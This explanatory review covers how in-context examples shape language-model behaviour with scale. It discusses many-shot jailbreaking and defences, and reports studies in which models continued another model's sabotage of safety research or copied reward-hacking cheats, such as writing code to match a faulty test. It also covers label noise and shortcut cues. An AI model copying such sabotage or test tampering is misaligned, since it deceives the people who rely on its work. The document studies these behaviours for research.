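Developers use post-training to stop a model from insulting people, giving dangerous advice or adopting a harmful persona. This training might erase the model's ability to behave that way, or it might only make the behaviour less likely by default. In the two-task Bayesian law, erasing the ability would lower p, the probability of the unwanted answers once the model has identified the task. Making the behaviour less likely by default would lower only ρ, the task's prior probability, which enough examples can overcome.

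Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that examples of unwanted behaviour follow the same kind of power law as examples of harmless tasks, and that larger models often need fewer of them. Anthropic suggested this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning in general, at least on some tasks.

### What post-training changes in small models

Arora and colleagues studied this with the small models they had trained on text from five random processes. They treated one process as the wanted behaviour and the other four as unwanted. They fine-tuned each model on text from the wanted process alone, using seven different amounts of data, then fitted the Bayesian law to the models' learning curves for all five processes.

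Once fine-tuning passed a threshold, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards the wanted process. The threshold was higher for larger models, so the same amount of fine-tuning changed the prior more in small models than in large ones. The models' knowledge of each process, measured by the fitted per-example probabilities, changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size.

Arora and colleagues conclude that light fine-tuning strongly changes the prior but not what a model knows about each task, and that suppressing an unwanted task takes more fine-tuning in a larger model. However, the models differed in training as well as size. To equalise pretraining compute, the researchers gave the 3-layer model 27 passes through the data and the 16-layer model only five.

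They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The preferred text came from the wanted process and the rejected text from one of the others. This changed what the models had learned about all five processes, and even made them worse at predicting the wanted one. This can happen because the method rewards a higher ratio of the preferred text's probability to the rejected text's, even if both probabilities fall. For example, if the preferred text's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the rejected text's falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 5 to 40.

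The Bayesian law fitted the models less well after post-training. Its typical error was 2.8% of the average probability before post-training, 7.0% after fine-tuning and 8.5% after preference training. The fit of the other formulas worsened by similar amounts. The estimates of prior and knowledge are therefore less reliable for the post-trained models.

### The same comparison in a public model

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three personality questionnaires. The instruction-tuned version had a lower prior on the unwanted behaviour, but with enough examples, the posterior probability of that behaviour levelled off at a high value in both versions. Instruction tuning delayed the behaviour but did not prevent it, perhaps because tuning uses much less compute than pretraining.

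This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the fitted constants can be unreliable, as they were for the logic questions. The instruction-tuned version also learned better from examples than the base version on everything except the harmful requests, so its training may have done more on those requests than lower the prior.

Bigelow and colleagues offer a more direct test, because their steering experiments left the weights fixed. Three of their five personas were harmful (psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic). Steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct away from a persona raised the number of examples the model needed to adopt it, and steering towards the persona lowered that number. In the longest prompts, the model matched the persona almost as fully as it could, whichever way the researchers had steered it.

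### What this means for defences

A defence that only lowers the prior on the unwanted behaviour has to lower it further for longer context windows. With α = 0.5 and the same strength of evidence as in the earlier calculations, the default remains more likely after N examples only if the prior odds against the unwanted behaviour are above e^(0.405·√N) to 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Prior odds needed against the behaviour |
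|---|---|
| 100 | 57 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 370,000 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 |

Post-training that is strong enough for a window of 100 examples could be far too weak for one of 10,000.

The other option is to make each example count for less, but that would slow useful learning too. If each example counted half as much, someone teaching the model an unusual set of labels would need 1,000 examples instead of 250. A better defence would reduce the weight of only the unwanted examples, or keep them from reaching the model.

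Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts of this kind. The model then needed more examples before it gave harmful answers, but it did eventually give them. Screening prompts by classifying and modifying them before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the success rate of attacks from 61% to 2%. Screening doesn't affect harmless in-context learning as long as it can distinguish harmless prompts from attacks. Shortening the context window would also work, but it would take away the benefits of long prompts.

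Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some showed a proper response after a run of unwanted behaviour, and others were ordinary conversations or number-sequence tasks meant to preserve in-context learning. They then measured how the loss on unwanted answers changed with the number of examples in the prompt.

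Fine-tuning made the curve much flatter, and on three of the four test sets, further examples no longer made the unwanted answer more likely. After 48 examples of insults, two other language models rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On a separate task that a model can learn only from examples, the two versions performed almost identically with up to 64 examples. The training seems to have reduced the influence of unwanted examples without slowing useful learning.

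On the fourth test set, the curve still sloped towards the unwanted answer. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures would begin at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as their model's 8,192-token limit allowed. If so, fine-tuning had again only delayed the behaviour. They think their training worked better than Anthropic's because it covered prompts written to get around input cleaning. They tested only one fairly small model, so it is unclear whether the curve would stay flat in a larger model given hundreds of examples. Fine-tuning also changed the model's style, and in long ordinary conversations both judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often.

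### Whether newer models still copy unwanted behaviour

Tests of newer models have mostly used a few examples or an unfinished task, rather than hundreds of examples. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave four Claude models a work history in which another model had begun to sabotage a research project. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four sabotaged research spontaneously, so the history affected three of them. When asked, all four could tell the test scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better in the tests.

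Opus 4.7 did much worse in a study of cheating on programming tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model with rewards for passing automatic tests, until it often passed by tampering with them. They then showed its passing submissions on other tasks to 14 models and counted how often each one cheated in the same ways. The table gives the results for nine of the 14.

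| Model shown the submissions | 3 submissions | 5 submissions | 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.0% | 12.7% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
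| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Several strong models often copied the cheating, and Qwen3 235B cheated more than four times as often with ten submissions as with three. But size alone does not explain the results, since the 27B Qwen model copied more than the 70B Llama and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all. Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7, and its rate barely rose with more submissions.

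A low rate can also mean that a model could not recognise or carry out the trick, which is a likely reason for some of the small models' scores. Copying also depended on the kind of cheat. When the submissions came from a 12B model that used a different trick, no model copied it more than 28% of the time.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents (language models that can use tools to carry out a task) would copy a cheat that their instructions explicitly forbade. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit honest code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

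Agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna, whose weights stayed fixed throughout, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

The example was not the only cause of the increase from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, with no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment kept the team instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

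| Model | No cheats | 1 cheat | 3 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat multiplied an agent's odds of cheating by about 62 for gpt-4.1, 31 for gpt-5.6-luna and 7 for gpt-5.6-terra. These figures are rough because each rate comes from 78 agents. For gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-terra, the next two cheats together added only about 23% as much to the log odds as the first. Under the law with α = 0.5, they would have added 73%. A single cheat shows an agent how to pass the test and suggests that cheating is allowed, so further cheats may add little.

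Both kinds of information seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the experimenters added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval encouraged the agents to cheat. But many agents still copied cheats that had no approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 in one comparison) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

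Warnings worked best before a cheat had gained approval. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat was marked as accepted. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a related study of persuasion, found that a brief warning in an agent's own instructions almost completely protected it against ideas that other agents were trying to spread.

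The effect of seeing an accepted cheat depended largely on what remained in the context. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

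Vaid's study covered six commercial models, whose sizes are not public, and two open models of 8 billion parameters each, so it was not a controlled comparison of model sizes. Both open models and every OpenAI model cheated more when they could see accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so its behaviour is more likely due to differences in training than to a lack of ability.

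## Why a larger model may be more sensitive to noisy examples

Examples can also mislead a model because the people who label them make mistakes. Larger models tend to follow wrong labels more than small ones do, and *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, by Zhenmei Shi and colleagues, offers a mathematical explanation. In their theory, small models use only the strongest features of the input, while larger models also use weaker ones, and errors in the examples can affect the answer through each extra feature. Shi and colleagues prove this for two simplified models.

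### Linear regression with a limited rank

The simpler model learns linear regression from its prompt. Each input is a vector, which here just means a list of numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of those numbers. With three numbers,

y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ define the task. They differ from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples to predict the label of a new input, q. When the numbers in the input are correlated, the theory uses uncorrelated combinations of them, called directions. The three numbers here are already uncorrelated, so each is a direction.

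The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified kind of attention that skips the step of making the attention weights add up to 1. After training, it computes

prediction = v₁·A₁·q₁ + v₂·A₂·q₂ + v₃·A₃·q₃

A₁ is the average of y·x₁ over the examples in the prompt, so it is positive if labels tend to be high when x₁ is high. A₂ and A₃ are the same averages for x₂ and x₃. The values v₁, v₂ and v₃ come from the model's attention matrix, which pretraining fixes. Shi and colleagues treat the rank of that matrix, r, as the model's size. The rank is the number of directions the model can use, from one in a rank-1 model to all of them in a full-rank model.

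If the labels in pretraining contain no errors, the best weights for a model of rank r are

v_i = N / ((N + 1)·λ_i + tr D)

for the r directions in which the inputs vary most, and zero for the rest. N is the number of examples in each pretraining prompt, and λ_i is the variance of the inputs in direction i. D is a matrix with all the variances on its diagonal, and tr D, its trace, is their sum. A small model therefore gives its directions the same weights that a larger model would, and ignores the others.

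Suppose that N is 20 and the variances are 4, 1 and 0.25, so that tr D is 5.25.

| Direction | Variance λ | Weight v | v·λ | (v·λ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

A full-rank model gives the weakest direction the largest weight, while a rank-1 model gives it none. The large weight makes up for small inputs. With many examples, A₃ settles at w₃·λ₃, which is only a quarter of the true w₃, so the model has to scale it up. The model recovers a share v·λ of the true effect. This share is only 48% in the third direction because pretraining prompts of 20 examples give a poor estimate of such a weak effect, and it is best to shrink a poor estimate.

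### How errors in the labels reach the prediction

Now suppose that each label in a test prompt of M examples contains a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². These errors give A_i an extra variance of σ²·λ_i/M. The model multiplies A_i by v_i and by q_i, whose average square is λ_i, so direction i adds (σ²/M)·(v_i·λ_i)² to the variance of the prediction. Adding up the directions gives

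variance from label noise = (σ²/M) · Σ (v_i·λ_i)²

The sum is about 1.61 for the full-rank model and 0.80 for the rank-1 model, so the same errors add twice as much variance to the full-rank model's predictions.

Shi and colleagues' formula for the total error includes the same term. The rest of the formula accounts for the signal in directions the model ignores, the shrinkage of the effects the model does recover, and the sampling error from having only M examples.

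Another of their theorems compares two model sizes on a task that depends only on directions both models use. The larger model's extra error is then

extra error = ((S + σ²)/M) · Σ (v_i·λ_i)²

where the sum covers only the additional directions and S is the variance of the correct labels. Going from rank 1 to full rank, the sum is about 0.81, which matches the difference between 1.61 and 0.80. Because the formula includes S, the larger model does worse here even if every label is correct. In a short prompt, irrelevant inputs will happen to correlate with the labels, and the larger model treats these coincidences as signal.

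Longer pretraining prompts widen the gap. If N is 1,000 instead of 20, every v·λ is close to 1, and the sums become 2.94 at full rank and 1.00 at rank 1. The noise variance is then roughly r·σ²/M, which is proportional to the rank r.

### Random errors and consistent bias

Random errors matter less as the prompt grows, because the formula divides their effect by M, the number of examples. If σ² is 4, label noise adds 0.40 to the full-rank model's expected squared error with 16 examples, but only 0.016 with 400. The rank-1 model avoids half of this added error in both cases, 0.20 with 16 examples and 0.008 with 400.

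A consistent bias in the labels can add error that more examples don't remove. Suppose the correct labels don't depend on the third input, but the person labelling the examples always raises or lowers the label based on that input, using the same rule. Suppose this bias has a variance of 4, like the random errors. A₃ then settles on a wrong value instead of zero, which adds 0.91 to the full-rank model's squared error however many examples the prompt holds. The rank-1 model ignores the third input, so the bias acts like random noise on its predictions and averages out. If the bias were in the first direction, both models would pick it up equally.

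Class labels behave similarly. If each label independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, wrong labels outnumber right ones in about 14% of prompts with 16 examples, but in only about 0.2% of prompts with 200. If each label is more likely to be wrong than right, adding examples makes the wrong rule look more certain.

Experiments on small transformers trained on artificial data are consistent with this explanation. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) randomly flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in the prompt. The model could reproduce the wrong labels it had seen and still classify new inputs correctly. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) gave each label a 30% chance of being replaced by a random wrong class. The model was about as accurate as standard methods, and its weights had nearly the same structure as when the labels were clean.

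Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, derive how noise affects a linear attention model that predicts the probability of each class. Part of the noise in the model's output shrinks in proportion to the number of examples in the test prompt. Another part comes from pretraining on too few prompts, and adding examples to the test prompt doesn't remove it.

Rysmakhanov and colleagues also point out that longer prompts always help their model because linear attention explicitly averages over its inputs. It is an open question whether other kinds of model behave this way. If a language model gives more weight to recent examples, as Llama 3.1 8B did with coin flips, random errors could stop shrinking long before the prompt reaches hundreds of examples.

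### Classification with few or many attention heads

Shi and colleagues' other simplified model does a classification task. Each input has d hidden features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, so it is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The model has to infer from the examples which pair determines the label. Most pretraining tasks use pairs from a group of k important features. Shi and colleagues measure this model's size by its number of attention heads instead of its rank.

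The best small model has just enough heads to handle every pair of important features. The best larger model has the same heads, some of them rescaled, plus others for the remaining pairs. With 2 important features out of 8, the small model has 4 heads and the larger one has 8. When the task uses the important pair, both models recover the signal perfectly, but the noise from the irrelevant features has twice the average squared size in the larger model. With k important features out of d, this ratio is (log₂ d + 1)/(log₂ k + 1).

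This result is weaker support for the explanation than it may seem, because every label in the prompt is correct. The noise comes from chance patterns in the irrelevant features, and it averages out as examples are added. The proof also requires tasks outside the important group to be very rare in pretraining. With 8 features, and the two relevant ones both equal to +1 in 35% of examples, such tasks must make up less than about 1.5% of pretraining tasks.

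### The tests on Llama models

Shi and colleagues' flipped-label tests used Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on five two-label tasks, including judging film reviews and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The results, reported only as graphs, show that the larger models did better when the labels were correct but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance. Compared with the chat models, the base models showed a similar or larger difference between sizes.

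In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured the final-layer attention between the label and each sentence. Over 100 prompts, Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both sentences, as the theory predicts. However, attention in one layer does not show that the irrelevant sentence changed any answers, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

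### Problems with the explanation

The main problem is that flipping every label produces a consistent, reversed rule rather than random noise. Shi and colleagues treat a growing share of flipped labels as a growing σ², which is reasonable only up to one half, where the labels carry no information about the task. Beyond that point, the labels become more consistent again. Accuracy far below 50%, such as the 22.5% that Wei and colleagues measured, is therefore a sign that the model learned the reversed rule, not that noise confused it.

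The linear model also gets the effect of flipped labels wrong. Its output is proportional to the labels, so reversing every label exactly reverses its prediction, whatever its rank. A rank-1 model would therefore follow flipped labels as readily as a full-rank one, but the small Llama models followed them less readily than the large ones. This is probably because real models have a prior about what the labels mean and the linear model doesn't. The theory better fits the vision-language test, where shuffling the labels hurt the largest model far more than the smallest.

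A small model is more robust to noise, but it also misses real signal. The table shows the total error, calculated with the formula, for two tasks in the earlier example with σ² = 4. In the first task, the correct label depends only on the first direction, with a weight of 1. In the second, it depends on all three directions, each with a weight of 1. The error on the second task equals the average error over the random tasks used in pretraining.

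| Examples | One direction, rank 1 | One direction, full rank | Three directions, rank 1 | Three directions, full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.45 | 4.07 | 3.95 | 4.86 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.30 | 0.19 |

On the task with one direction, the small (rank-1) model is always better, but its advantage almost disappears in long prompts. On the task with three directions, the large (full-rank) model overtakes it at 8 examples and is far ahead by 100. The small model would win on that task with 16 examples only if the noise variance exceeded about 16, which is three times the variance of the correct labels. With 100 examples, the noise variance would have to exceed about 130. Random errors should therefore make a large model do worse than a small one mostly in short prompts.

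Shi and colleagues also assume that the model never saw noisy labels in pretraining. In *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) study nearly the same one-layer model but include label noise in pretraining too. Each added rank then lowers the error averaged over tasks, provided the test prompts resemble the pretraining prompts. With the same variances, 20 examples and σ² = 4, their formula gives errors of 1.82 at rank 1, 1.16 at rank 2 and 1.07 at rank 3, excluding the unavoidable noise in the new label.

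The larger model benefits because it learns from noisy training to rely less on weak directions. The share of the true effect that it recovers falls from 48% to 34% in the third direction, but only from 90% to 86% in the first. Li and colleagues' result does not contradict Shi and colleagues' theorem, since the smaller model can still do better on a particular task that uses only the strongest direction. The result shows that extra capacity need not make a model less robust on average if its training included similar noise. Much of the text that language models learn from contains mistakes, so the assumption of error-free pretraining labels is hard to defend.

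Rank is also only a stand-in for size, because a larger language model usually has more layers as well as wider ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not easily extend to real transformers.

### Depth, width and context length

More layers can make a model more robust to noise. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained linear attention models with one to seven layers on regression prompts. Each prompt had 20 examples with 10 input dimensions. The amount of label noise varied between prompts, and the models had to infer it. Models with two layers acted as if every prompt had the same moderate amount of noise. Models with three or more layers did better across the whole range of noise levels.

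The deeper models did this partly by shrinking their predictions when the labels looked noisy. With n examples and inputs of variance 1, the ideal shrinkage factor is about n/(n + σ²). For 20 examples, that is 0.95 when σ² is 1 and 0.44 when σ² is 25. When the noise could be large, models with five or more layers matched or beat a standard statistical method that estimates the noise and is tuned for the problem. A restricted version that could not adjust to the noise this way still performed poorly even with more layers.

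When trained on only two noise levels, more flexible models with unrestricted attention matrices had lower errors at those levels than models with simpler diagonal matrices, but higher errors at other levels. This is some evidence that a more flexible model can be more fragile, at least when the noise level differs from those in training.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, find that depth helps only when examples are scarce, if the inputs have the same variances and correlations in every prompt. Suppose all input directions have equal variance and the labels are noise-free. With as many examples as input dimensions, a one-layer model leaves about half of the original error, according to Li and colleagues' formula, while a model with unlimited depth could remove all of it. With ten times as many examples, the one-layer model leaves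 only about 9%.

A model trained this way is fragile if the inputs later change, because its weights depend on the variances in its pretraining data. According to Bordelon and colleagues' formula, adding layers reduces the error from a small change in variance but greatly increases the error from a large one. If the variance in one direction becomes 1.5 times as large, the squared error with unlimited examples is 25% of the signal in that direction for a one-layer model and 0.4% for a four-layer model. If the variance triples, the error is 4 times the signal for the one-layer model and 256 times for the four-layer model.

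When the correlations among the inputs vary between prompts, the model has to learn a more general method, and adding depth or width reduces error even with unlimited examples. The error is approximately a sum of power-law terms for training time, width, depth and number of examples. A larger model's learning curve has a lower floor but the same exponent, so hundreds of extra examples would not let a small model catch up. This result is for clean labels, so it does not establish how size affects sensitivity to noise.

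The length of the pretraining prompts also affects accuracy. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) proves that a one-layer model is close to the best possible method when test prompts are about as long as pretraining prompts, and worse when the lengths differ. In the worked example, the full-rank model has an error of 0.19 with 1,000 examples, of which 0.17 comes from shrinkage that suited prompts of 20 examples. Adding more examples cannot remove this part of the error. Pretraining on prompts of 1,000 examples would almost eliminate the shrinkage, but it would make the model nearly twice as sensitive to label noise in a short prompt.

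## Whether larger models follow misleading patterns in the examples more

A prompt can mislead a model even when every label in it is correct. If all the positive reviews in a prompt mention the director and none of the negative ones do, a model could sort new reviews by looking for the director's name instead of for praise. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the answers in the examples but is irrelevant to the task. Unlike random labelling errors, a shortcut doesn't average out in long prompts.

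To test for shortcuts, researchers attach a cue to one label in the examples and then put the same cue on a question where it points to the wrong answer:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of noise and no plot.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The jokes fall flat and the ending is worse. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment:
```

The model answers "negative" if it relies on the meaning of the last review and "positive" if it relies on the cue. The drop in its accuracy compared with ordinary reviews measures how much it relies on the cue.

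### The first experiments

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this test with four examples per prompt on two GPT-2 models and four of Meta's OPT models. The cue was either a common word or the sentence above. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the sentence lowered accuracy by 21.8 points for OPT 1.3B and 33.7 points for OPT 13B. They concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. A survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, presents this as a general finding and suggests that larger models are more susceptible because they learn more from examples.

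The full results are less clear. The table shows drops in points. CR is a set of product reviews. The last column averages the drops for both cues over all four datasets.

| Model | SST-2, sentence cue | CR, sentence cue | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 21.8 | 49.8 | 19.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | 27.4 | 58.6 | 18.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 23.6 | 49.2 | 19.5 |
| OPT 13B | 33.7 | 34.6 | 25.9 |

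On CR, the largest model had the smallest drop. The drop did not grow with every increase in model size in any of the eight tests. The average drop was nearly the same for the three smaller models, so the trend depends on the 13B model alone.

The GPT-2 results don't show a steady trend either. The smaller GPT-2 model scored about 50% on the review datasets without a cue, so its small losses on two of them are little evidence that it resists shortcuts. On CR, the sentence cut its accuracy to about 10%, so even a very small model can follow a cue. The larger GPT-2 model followed the sentence more than any OPT model did, though it is smaller than all of them. Its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 63.3% to 15.2%, while OPT 13B scored 62.3% with the cue.

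Tang and colleagues also had the models pick out a director's name or a departure date from a sentence. A symbol or word marked the right answer in the examples but a wrong one in the test sentence. They report that larger models were more vulnerable here too, but OPT 13B lost less accuracy than OPT 1.3B in all four of these tests.

In prompts with eight examples, a cue in only one example lowered accuracy more than a cue in all four examples with the same label. If the model were estimating how well the cue predicts the label, four matches should have had more effect, because they are better evidence than one. The model may instead be copying the label that followed the same sentence earlier, as an induction head would. The effect also shrank as the number of examples rose from two to eight, so it may not indicate what happens in prompts with hundreds.

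### Length as a shortcut

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, studied whether models learn to predict a label from text length, a shortcut they cannot learn by copying a phrase. For the in-context examples, they chose the longest available texts with one label and the shortest with the other, keeping every label correct. They then compared accuracy on test texts of different lengths. A model that has learned the shortcut does well on short texts with the same label as the short examples, and badly on long texts with that label.

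With 16 examples, models from five families, with between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, showed this bias. Schoch and Ji varied the number of examples from 2 to 32 for two of the models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. The bias generally appeared at about 8 examples and usually grew as more were added, even though the texts for the two labels became closer in length. They became closer because a longer prompt has to include less extreme texts. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough to cause a bias.

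Schoch and Ji compared four OPT models, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found that the bias did not consistently rise or fall with size.

The two-task Bayesian law may explain why more examples can strengthen this kind of shortcut. Suppose a model could predict the labels from either meaning or length. The task is hard, so judging by meaning gives each correct label a probability of only 0.80. Length fits every example, so judging by length gives 0.95. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of length by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The odds grow by a factor of 4 after 8 examples, 16 after 16 examples and 245 after 32.

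If the model could judge by meaning as reliably as by length, the ratio would be 1 and no number of biased examples would favour the shortcut. A larger model may draw more evidence from each example, which favours the shortcut, but it may also understand the task better, which removes the shortcut's advantage. Both of Schoch and Ji's main datasets, which test whether one sentence implies or restates another, were designed to be difficult, so the shortcut probably had a large advantage.

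### Correct examples that teach the wrong rule

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, two of which use correct but misleading examples.

In the first task, called hindsight neglect, the model has to decide whether a bet was a good idea. One item describes a player with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The player wins the $5. The right answer is that the bet was a mistake, because the average result is a loss of $46.70. But the prompt has ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model could answer all ten correctly by checking only whether the player won.

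Small models did no better than guessing. Accuracy began to fall below chance at around 10^22 operations of training compute, about the amount used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. By then the models could identify who won but could not assess the odds. Accuracy kept falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

The second task, repetitive algebra, tests whether models favour the most recent example. The prompt has nine simple equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a question whose answer is 39. A model that copies the latest answer will be wrong. A high score doesn't prove that a model can do the algebra, because it could also get the right answer by copying the most common one. Accuracy fell with size for GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher models and a family of Anthropic models. It mostly rose, or fell and then rose, for OPT and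 the instruction-following GPT-3 models.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the prize tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, including hindsight neglect, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased. On repetitive algebra, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 22.0% at 1B parameters to 90.6% at 540B.

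The table shows accuracy on hindsight neglect with the original prompt and with one more solved item. That item contained another ten misleading bets and one bet whose outcome did not match its odds. In the last row, the item also included worked reasoning.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| One solved item added | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
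| Same item with worked reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

Wei and colleagues propose that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which here is judging a bet by its outcome. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models do the real one. This fits the results, but they call it speculative and did not measure how well the models could do the distractor task alone. The first step of the curve, from 1B to 8B, also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the 8B model on 780 billion.

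If this explanation is right, a trend over a limited range of model sizes does not reliably predict what larger models will do. OPT 13B might have followed cues more than the smaller OPT models because it was in the middle of such a curve, or the increase might have been due to chance.

### How newer models do

Newer models have largely solved both prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on them and found nearly perfect accuracy in most cases, whether the models reasoned briefly or at length. Both datasets have been public for years, so some of this success could come from the models having seen them in training.

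Reasoning models can still follow less familiar shortcuts. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the prompt begins with easy multiple-choice questions that have a black square beside each correct answer. The real question then has a square beside an option that may be wrong. When the square changed a model's answer, a DeepSeek reasoning model mentioned the square in 25% of cases and a Gemini reasoning model in 35%, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the non-reasoning models.

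In one case, Gemini worked out the correct answer but chose the marked option because it took the squares to be part of the required format. A model that knows the answer can still follow a shortcut if it infers from the examples that the user wants the marked option. Better knowledge of the subject would not prevent this kind of mistake.

A larger study, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026), tested open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a cue pointing to a wrong option. Cues included an earlier example containing the same question with the wrong answer, a user's guess, and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. Depending on the model and cue, models switched to the cued option on 4% to 98% of these questions.

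These different cues seem to work in much the same way. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue reversed between 69% and 92% of the changed answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The heads behind this effect already existed after pretraining, and base models often followed cues in plain text.

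Size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a model can be misled, because post-training also changed how strongly the models followed cues. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for two open families, strengthened the cues' effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was a 70B model, where the effect did not change, but that model's weights had also changed 45 times less than the 8B model's. Two assistants built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model also differed clearly in how far a cue shifted their probabilities.

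These tests used a few cues rather than hundreds of biased examples. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) came closer, with 128 examples of operations on binary numbers in each test prompt, but it varied the models' training rather than their size. Models trained with more examples per prompt showed a larger gap in loss between prompts whose examples supported the right answer and prompts whose examples conflicted with it. The gap remained when every model received identical test prompts, so it came from training. Training a model to use examples better can evidently also make misleading examples more harmful.

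### Balanced and varied examples

The simplest remedy is to choose examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Schoch and Ji tested this on models they had fine-tuned to have a length bias. Sixteen randomly chosen examples in the prompt largely removed the bias in Llama 3 8B. Examples with the opposite length pattern worked less well, because the model learned the opposite bias from them.

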